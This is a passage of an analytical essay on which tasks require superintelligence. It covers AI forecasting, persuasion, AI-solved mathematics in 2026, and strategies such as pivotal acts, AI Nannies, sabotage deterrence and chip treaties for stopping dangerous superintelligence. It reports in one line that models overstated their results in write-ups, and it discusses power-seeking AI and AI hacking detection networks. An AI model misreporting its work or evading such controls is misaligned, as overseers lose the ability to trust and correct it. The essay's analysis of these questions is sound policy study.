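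This would be expected if markets already predicted as well as possible, but other evidence suggests that there is some room for improvement. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system's forecasts were less accurate than market prices, but the average of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. If the prices had already captured everything predictable, including the AI's forecasts could not have improved accuracy.

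Evidence from economic forecasting is also mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank's model had an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for its economists. Two such different methods might have reached the same limit on prediction, or they might lack the same data. By contrast, Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reported that an AI beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. This may not show ability far above that of humans, because earnings exceed analysts' estimates more often than they fall short, so a forecaster could do well just by guessing slightly higher.

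Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. Any forecaster that keeps improving will match people at some point, so the bots' matching them in 2026 doesn't show that they will stop there. If the bots still only matched people after several more years, while AI improved at everything else, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

There are reasons to expect AI forecasters to pull ahead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the bots still have faults that are easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages. The bots can also do a week of his research in half an hour, and one of his company's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a precedent in protein structure prediction,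 where people's accuracy levelled off at about 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The plateau had come from the limits of the people working on the problem. But proteins follow fixed physical laws, and voters may not be as predictable.

Even if AI becomes better than humans at forecasting, the task may not require superintelligence. The advantages de Neufville describes are speed and wide reading, which an AI workforce would also have.

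### Can anyone be talked into anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that many experiments test something easier. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. Neither test shows whether an AI could persuade a guard to open a vault.

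A better experiment would measure how often people accept a real loss and compare AI with skilled human persuaders who have the same time and information. Ethical rules keep the losses in such experiments small, so the claim is hard to test for large losses, where it matters most.

Swindlers persuade some people to hand over their life savings, so self-interest is not a complete defence against persuasion, but most people who receive a fraudulent message ignore it. An AI could do far more damage than a swindler without being any more persuasive in a single conversation, because it could hold millions of conversations and continue each for months. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how far their prediction should allow for people's limited patience. An AI workforce would also have the patience that people lack. Persuading one particular well-informed person to do something ruinous, on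 the first attempt, is much harder and may be beyond any intelligence.

### How restating a task can make it possible

Nobody will ever forecast the exact weather in a city a year ahead, but protecting the city from storms doesn't require such a forecast. Engineers can use past records and climate models to estimate how strong storms in the region can get and how often they come. They can then build sea walls, drains and stronger roofs, and a forecast a few days ahead gives people time to leave. Cities already do all this without superintelligence, though an AI workforce might do it more cheaply.

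Many impossible tasks become possible after a similar change. No one can name the winner of an election forty years from now, because some of the candidates may not have been born, but a government can write laws that will work whoever wins. Adding "exact", "every", "certain" or "best possible" to a hard task often makes it impossible.

An impossible task can sometimes be replaced with a feasible one that serves the same purpose. A couple planning an outdoor wedding next year can't find out now whether it will rain, but they can hire a tent. A historian who wants the exact words of a letter that burned unread has no such substitute.

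## Did famous open problems in mathematics require superintelligence?

Mathematics is the best available field for checking judgements that a task needs superintelligence, because famous problems stayed open for decades, people said in advance what solving them would take, and AI systems solved several of them in 2026.

### What people expected

Researchers sometimes call a task "AI-complete" if any system that can do it must also be able to do everything else people can do. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human chess player would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

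The usual example in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is never much larger than the square root of *x*.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts a story from Bostrom's 2014 book in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The story warns about badly chosen goals and doesn't imply that a proof would take that much hardware. After the hypothesis was proved, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it as a warning sign over three decades. *Claude and Levent Alpöge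 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post. Tao had been more specific before the proof, saying in March 2026 that mathematicians were fairly sure it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

None of these statements is an explicit claim that a proof would require superintelligence. The forecasts are easier to check against what happened. According to Williams, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The expected date on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and it was 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz points out that many people there rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well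 after 2026.

### Four results of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The Decoder reported that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, Gowers thought that the model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics but that no person deserved credit for the solution itself.

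The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models found a proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. OpenAI named no human authors. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

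The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in November. The company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

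The Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. His 41-day timeline, from October 6 to November 16, starts with a result that OpenAI had just published. By his account, he decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the real setting that resembled it. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the coverage, describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human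 expert.

These systems were skilled, but each also had an exact statement to prove or disprove, and nobody had to run an experiment.

### How many problems fell

A few spectacular results could be luck, so the overall rate matters more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

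An older estimate gives a sense of scale. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in half a year is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35.

The actual number was about 90 times higher. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its figure, but those biases would have to be enormous to explain the gap. A ranking by mentions, however, measures fame better than difficulty.

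djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a lucky guess can settle a problem. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

An unreleased OpenAI model failed on most of the problems it attempted. It tried about 4,000, and OpenAI's October 6 release contained 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

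Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to a company statement reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each complete solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

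One result in the October release, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, came from a different and probably much more expensive procedure. It was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was proved six weeks after the result.

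### Where the same generation of models fell short

These successes did not carry over to all research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they still did not fully solve the task and had already seen the human method.

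Claude Fable 5 had done much better in mathematics. In July it produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that, according to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had failed to solve since 1939.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

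One training method and two research questions are a small sample. The Epoch AI comparison is also harsh, because it compares the models with a human success. Many researchers who try to invent a better training method presumably achieve little or nothing, and nobody publishes their scores. Still, the models failed at research that people had recently done, even though they solved mathematical problems that no person had solved.

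### Expert ability or narrow superhuman skill?

None of the systems that solved these problems is superintelligent, since superhuman skill in a single field does not count as superintelligence. The problems therefore did not require superintelligence. It is still uncertain whether expert-level ability would have been enough, given sufficient copies and time, or whether the problems needed a system that is superhuman at mathematics.

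Several details suggest that experts could have solved these problems. Many of the new proofs combine known ideas from distant fields. Roman Sauer, another mathematician whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts, found a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeros of the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system that knew every field could find such combinations even if it reasoned no better than a good mathematician.

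Some open problems had also simply lacked attention. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that as the site's audience grew, 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. In some cases, someone had solved the problem years earlier and the site had missed it.

On the other hand, the speed is hard to explain by expert ability alone. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At three-quarters of a word per token and 150 words a minute, a person would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time talking to say that much. Human mathematicians have often spent longer than that on a single famous problem and failed. By djbinder's count, the whole profession solved an average of fewer than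 one of the top 100 problems a year between 1992 and 2025.

These systems seem superhuman at solving open problems, but a task doesn't necessarily need all the skill of the system that first does it. If the world has 100,000 research mathematicians, their work from 1992 to 2025 comes to 3.4 million expert-years. A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do that much work in about four months. If each expert-year of their work were only as productive as a human's, the copies might have solved as many of the top 100 problems in those months as the profession did in 34 years, and perhaps caught up with the record of 2026 within a year.

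This estimate errs in the workforce's favor. The problems still open in 2026 were the ones mathematicians had already tried hardest to solve, and a proof in which each step depends on the one before can't be divided among workers. A million copies would also cost far more than the systems that did the work. An expert-level workforce could plausibly have solved many of the 32 problems, but nobody knows whether it would have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

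The uncertainty arises partly because the definition of "requires" compares a superintelligence only with an AI workforce. It omits systems that are far better than every expert in one field but ordinary or poor in others. If such a system can do a task, the task does not require superintelligence, even if no number of expert-level copies could do it. The simplest fix is to let the workforce use narrow superhuman systems as tools, as chess players use engines and biologists use AlphaFold. Anyone who claims that a task requires superintelligence must then show that a workforce with these tools would also fail.

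Williams raises the possibility that a system able to solve the hardest mathematical problems would still struggle to plan a wedding. He also considers the opposite reading, that the Riemann proof shows superintelligence is close. The proof alone is not enough to decide between these readings, but the results on training methods and open-ended research favour the first, at least for the models tested in 2026.

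With both chess and the Riemann hypothesis, a narrower system did what people had associated with general or dangerously advanced AI. But this record can only contain errors that overestimate what a task requires. A narrow system can show that a task doesn't require superintelligence by doing it, whereas nobody can confirm that a task does require superintelligence until a superintelligence exists. A long list of mistaken judgements is a good reason to ask for arguments, but it does not show that every such judgement is mistaken.

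### When answers are expensive to check

All four proofs were easy to check, which mattered a great deal for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. His short outline made no sense to specialists. One told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

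Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one with the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step, so nobody had to understand the argument to check it.

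A system that is usually wrong is much less useful without such a check. Suppose the October model had answered all 4,000 problems and gotten 234 right, and that human reviewers accepted every right answer and caught most of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,883 | 11% |
| 90% | 377 | 38% |
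| 99% | 38 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 4 | 98% |

Reviewers who caught nine wrong answers in ten would still accept more wrong answers than right ones. In medicine or engineering, where a wrong answer can kill people, even the results in the third row would be unacceptable. Testing each candidate answer properly could take years.

Training methods fall in between. Anyone can measure how well a method works, but each measurement takes a training run. Yudkowsky expects the techniques behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. The Epoch AI result is modest evidence against this for the models tested. It suggests that the compute a test takes matters as well as its reliability, since a model can learn from millions of checks only if each one takes little compute.

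A checker also confirms only the exact statement someone gives it, and many practical goals have no exact statement. Even within mathematics, the number theorist Frank Calegari doubts that solving listed problems amounts to mastering a field. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), he wrote that the October release had made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other areas. He added that solving all of them would no more "solve" number theory than the periodic table solved chemistry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas.

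AI may also make it easier to check work that has no formal proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. AI could similarly expose errors in a drug design or an engineering plan, but a design with no visible errors can still fail in practice.

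## Does stopping others from building a dangerous superintelligence require one?

Stopping companies and governments from building a superintelligence differs from the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 because it involves opponents who can resist. Until one of them succeeds, though, those opponents are only people, perhaps with an AI workforce of their own. The length of the task is a greater difficulty, since prevention has to start before the first dangerous system exists and then keep working, possibly for decades, while building such a system gets cheaper.

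### Pivotal acts

A *pivotal act* is a deliberate action that permanently changes the world's situation, usually by preventing anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Yudkowsky coined the term, and his standard example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. He imagines swarms of tiny machines searching the planet for these chips and melting them. He chose this example as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require, and he doesn't recommend carrying it out.

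Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today might also count, since they might find a way to make superintelligence safe. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because rival developers could carry on as before. Destroying every chip factory is a borderline case. Countries would rebuild the factories within a generation, but a ten-year delay could be decisive if AI would otherwise kill everyone within two years.

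In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no pivotal act is both strong enough to work and weak enough to be safe. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who disagrees with him about what follows, quotes the central passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). The argument has five steps:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will be able to, and some of them will be careless.
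2. A careful developer therefore can't make the world safe just by being careful. It has to stop everyone else.
3. People can't do this today, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped.
4. An AI that could do it would have to do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and a system that powerful is dangerous unless its makers have given it the right goals.
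5. Nobody has thought of an exception, which would be an act that takes only a weak and harmless AI but still stops every other developer.

The fifth step has the weakest evidence. A small community looked for such an act and did not find one, which is a reason to doubt that one exists but far from proof.

The fourth step is more plausible, but it shows only that the AI would be dangerous, not that it would be a superintelligence. An AI workforce could be dangerous too, as Amodei warned. So even if all five steps are correct, an AI workforce might be enough to stop the other developers.

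### Engineering and politics

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a fuller version in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people can. Some of its premises are about engineering and others about politics.

| Premise | Mainly about |
|---|---|
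| An AI powerful enough for a pivotal act will tend to seek power and remove threats, whatever its goals | Engineering |
| Developers won't know how to make an early system safely want to carry out the act | Engineering |
| Some early developers will be able to build systems that could kill everyone | Engineering |
| Many others will be able to do so within months or a few years | Both |
| At least one of them will do it | Politics |
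| No breakthrough in making AI safe will come first | Engineering |
| No breakthrough in global coordination will come first | Politics |

Bensinger states that the premises about the spread of AI hold unless someone carries out a pivotal act or governments enforce a sufficiently strict global ban. The case for a pivotal act therefore concerns what to do if governments don't enforce such a ban. He adds that MIRI is pessimistic about governments mostly because it expects AI to improve very fast, and only partly because it has a low opinion of them.

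His essay also contains evidence on both sides of the question about a workforce. In a footnote, he imagines careful developers whose minds run on computers at 1,000 times the speed of everyone else's. He thinks they could probably watch the world for dangerous projects, and intervene if necessary, without much trouble. These developers would be very similar to an AI workforce because they would be fast but no cleverer than people.

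On the other side, Bensinger quotes an argument that the quality of thinking matters more than its quantity, because 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't. That is true, but the AIs in an AI workforce would correspond to the engineers. The argument would show a need for superintelligence only if some step in stopping the other developers were as far beyond experts as writing software is beyond six-year-olds. Designing machines that find and melt chips all over the world might be such a step, but sending inspectors into data centres is not.

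The third step of Yudkowsky's argument also depends on who is acting. One AI company can't stop another by force, but governments can close companies down, and they don't need AI to do it. Yudkowsky himself has since argued for this. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, explains how states could halt AI development with powers they already have.

### One developer or many institutions?

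Critch agrees that a weak AI could not carry out a pivotal act on its own, but he concludes that no single developer should plan one. If a company intends to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear it might destroy the world by mistake and hurry to build a powerful AI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies' property and ignore national borders. Its managers would then have to worry that one of these employees might someday turn an AI against them.

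Critch proposes a *pivotal process* instead, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. One institution could design the devices and others could install them in their own countries. He expects this to be safer because it happens piece by piece, and easier because it causes less alarm, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

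Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what the network would do if it were based in the United States and detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. A third said that a system able to detect rogue AI would be complex and need constant updates, so a clever AI could probably hack it.

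These are good objections to the pulse network, but they don't count much against dividing the work among institutions. Any effective halt involves some coercion, whether one company imposes it or a hundred governments agree to it, but an agreement gives those who lose out someone to appeal to. A better objection is that there is no institution to which anyone could submit such a plan for all of humanity. People who favour acting unilaterally mostly do so because they don't believe they could ever persuade governments. Critch has argued that they might not have to rely on argument alone, since AI companies will build systems with alarming abilities before they reach superintelligence and can demonstrate those abilities to outsiders.

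### AI Nannies

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested using an AI to stop people from building a dangerous superintelligence. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threaten its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. He hopes people would know how to build the more intelligent AI well by then. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents superintelligence forever.

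Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", but he also suggests it would be about as far above people as people are above apes. A gap that wide would make it a superintelligence, so building a Nanny would mean building what it is supposed to prevent.

He wants the Nanny to be this intelligent so that it can recognise a rival project in time, as a person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. He believes that a Nanny is still much easier to build safely than an AI that keeps improving itself, because it would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems involved in making a self-improving AI safe. This seems right for a system that controls the world's robots, because a mistake in its goals could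 last for two centuries and the people who noticed it might be unable to do anything about it.

Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, shares this worry. His paper *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes using a copy of a human mind instead. Turchin has also proposed a version that needs only narrow AI. The secret service of a nuclear power would use narrow systems for codebreaking, intelligence work and military planning until it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It would then force other countries to accept inspections, and a global "AI police" would watch anyone who might build a dangerous system.

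An AI workforce could easily handle the policing part of this plan. Perhaps 30,000 people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. A million AI copies running at ten times human speed could do the work of more than 300 full-time human watchers for each of those people. The problem is that a government with that many watchers could also follow every journalist and opposition politician.

Getting the advantage is less certain. Turchin expects it to last no more than about a year, and the state that has it may not know, because its rivals hide their abilities. That state would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues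 that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, narrow AI would be unlikely to do better, and an attempt could end in nuclear war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can stop its rivals from building something without dominating them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each great power threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The great powers can already do all of this, so the plan requires no advanced AI.

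Stopping a rival by sabotage does require seeing the attempt coming. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliation is not the main threat in superintelligence deterrence. The sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Spies can photograph a data centre, but it looks much the same whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI power the way they count planes or missiles, and that two sides may each come to believe they would win a war.

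A state trying to stop a rival from building a dangerous superintelligence could act too late to prevent it, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary business project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a threat to stop a rival works only if leaders on all sides already believe in it, but notes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

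Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics along similar lines in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority. States would therefore be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anybody planned for it, and agreed rules could make that temptation less dangerous. This is a fair reply to critics who compare deterrence with peace, but a weaker one to those who compare it with a treaty, which would give the two sides a way to check their suspicions before acting on them.

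Deterrence is also temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to undermine it. Sabotage works against a few enormous data centres in known locations but would be nearly useless against thousands of small ones. The threat is aimed at states that want to dominate, so it might not stop the great powers from moving towards superintelligence together at a pace they all accept.

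### A treaty on chips and research

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to prevent superintelligence for as long as it remains dangerous. The United States and China would lead a coalition with the power to inspect. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent outside a monitored facility.

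The limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the proposed maximum, and the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

States could enforce most of a halt on AI development with ordinary equipment. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, explains that making advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the 200-ton machines needed to produce them. Copying this supply chain would probably take a technologically advanced country more than ten years. Training a leading model takes more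 than 100,000 chips, and each uses about as much electricity as an American home. A government that hid 200,000 of them inside a mountain and ran them on diesel would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day.

The treaty needs no pivotal act, because the states that own the chips would agree to control them. Those states could even destroy all the chips with ordinary industrial shredders, the same result that Yudkowsky's tiny machines would achieve by force. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI, and they accept that this would let a country break the agreement more quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

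Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty lacks political support. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to bind everyone, and it lets the coalition impose sanctions and then, if a project still doesn't stop, disrupt it. Disrupting a project carries some of the same risk of war as deterrence.

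Such a treaty would also give inspectors and governments a great deal of power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds that dependence on one chip supply chain makes restraint easier, but warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong argument if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If that is unlikely, there is less to justify the harm done by surveillance.

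### Bills in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed several laws that would do part of what is needed to stop others from building a dangerous superintelligence, but none had passed by early December 2026. The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

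Other bills would regulate AI instead of banning it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

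Although approval before release is a sensible rule for most products, since a faulty car does no harm in the factory, a dangerous superintelligence might do harm before anyone applied to release it. A law meant to prevent one therefore has to cover training and internal use. The ban would cover both, and evaluators inside the companies might. A national law can't bind foreign developers, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a perfect American ban might gain only about half a year unless other countries followed.

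### Ten years or for ever?

Every proposal that relies on finding data centres gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose that training a dangerous superintelligence takes *N* chips today, that inspectors can find any group of more than *n* chips, and that better algorithms divide the number of chips needed by *r* each year. Somebody could then train one in secret after

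*T* = ln(*N*/*n*) / ln(*r*) years.

Nobody knows *N*, but 100,000 chips is a reasonable illustration because a leading model now takes roughly that many. The draft treaty sets *n* at 16. The result then depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, low end | 1.54-fold | 20 years |
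| The same, central estimate | 3.22-fold | 7.5 years |
| The same, high end | 6.75-fold | 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 4.9 years |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 3.2 years |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 2.1 years |

The estimates measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates how quickly the cost of running open models at a fixed level of ability has changed, excluding the effect of better hardware. It finds about the same rate in older studies of training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the training of leading models.

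MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how much less computing later models need to match an earlier model's level. A LessWrong commenter objected that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used far more computing than they needed. Later developers can also train on the earlier model's answers. Both effects would be smaller if the halt came before anyone had built a dangerous system, because there would be none to copy.

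An error in *N* matters little. If a superintelligence takes a million chips instead of 100,000, a threefold yearly improvement makes up the difference in about two years. An evader who lets the work take ten times as long needs only a tenth of the chips, which is equivalent to about two years of improvement. Tightening the limit from 16 chips to one would gain inspectors only two and a half years.

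A ten-year halt therefore requires slowing research as well as controlling chips. With these numbers, *r* has to stay below about 2.4 for the halt to last ten years. For a century, it has to stay below 1.09, an improvement of 9 percent a year. For a permanent halt, the total improvement can never reach a factor of 6,250.

Scher and colleagues include a ban on certain AI research for this reason. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough that interviews and whistleblowers would be of some use. Most researchers would probably obey the law, but one discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

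Limits on chips might also slow the research itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both help more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly found that some improvements did almost nothing at small scale or even made models worse. Somebody with 16 hidden chips would then gain less from past discoveries than the table assumes, and would have trouble testing new ones.

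Still, a shortage of chips has not stopped capable teams. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2.8 million chip-hours despite American export controls. Sixteen of those chips would have taken 20 years to train it. After three years of threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, they would take about nine months.

AI that does research could use up the remaining time much faster. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that can automate AI development, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Rendall and colleagues think AI's large role in programming may already be an early stage of that automation. An expert-level AI workforce would be very useful to inspectors, but an evader who got a copy could use it to look for better algorithms,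 so a halt that allowed such a workforce would need to control where it ran.

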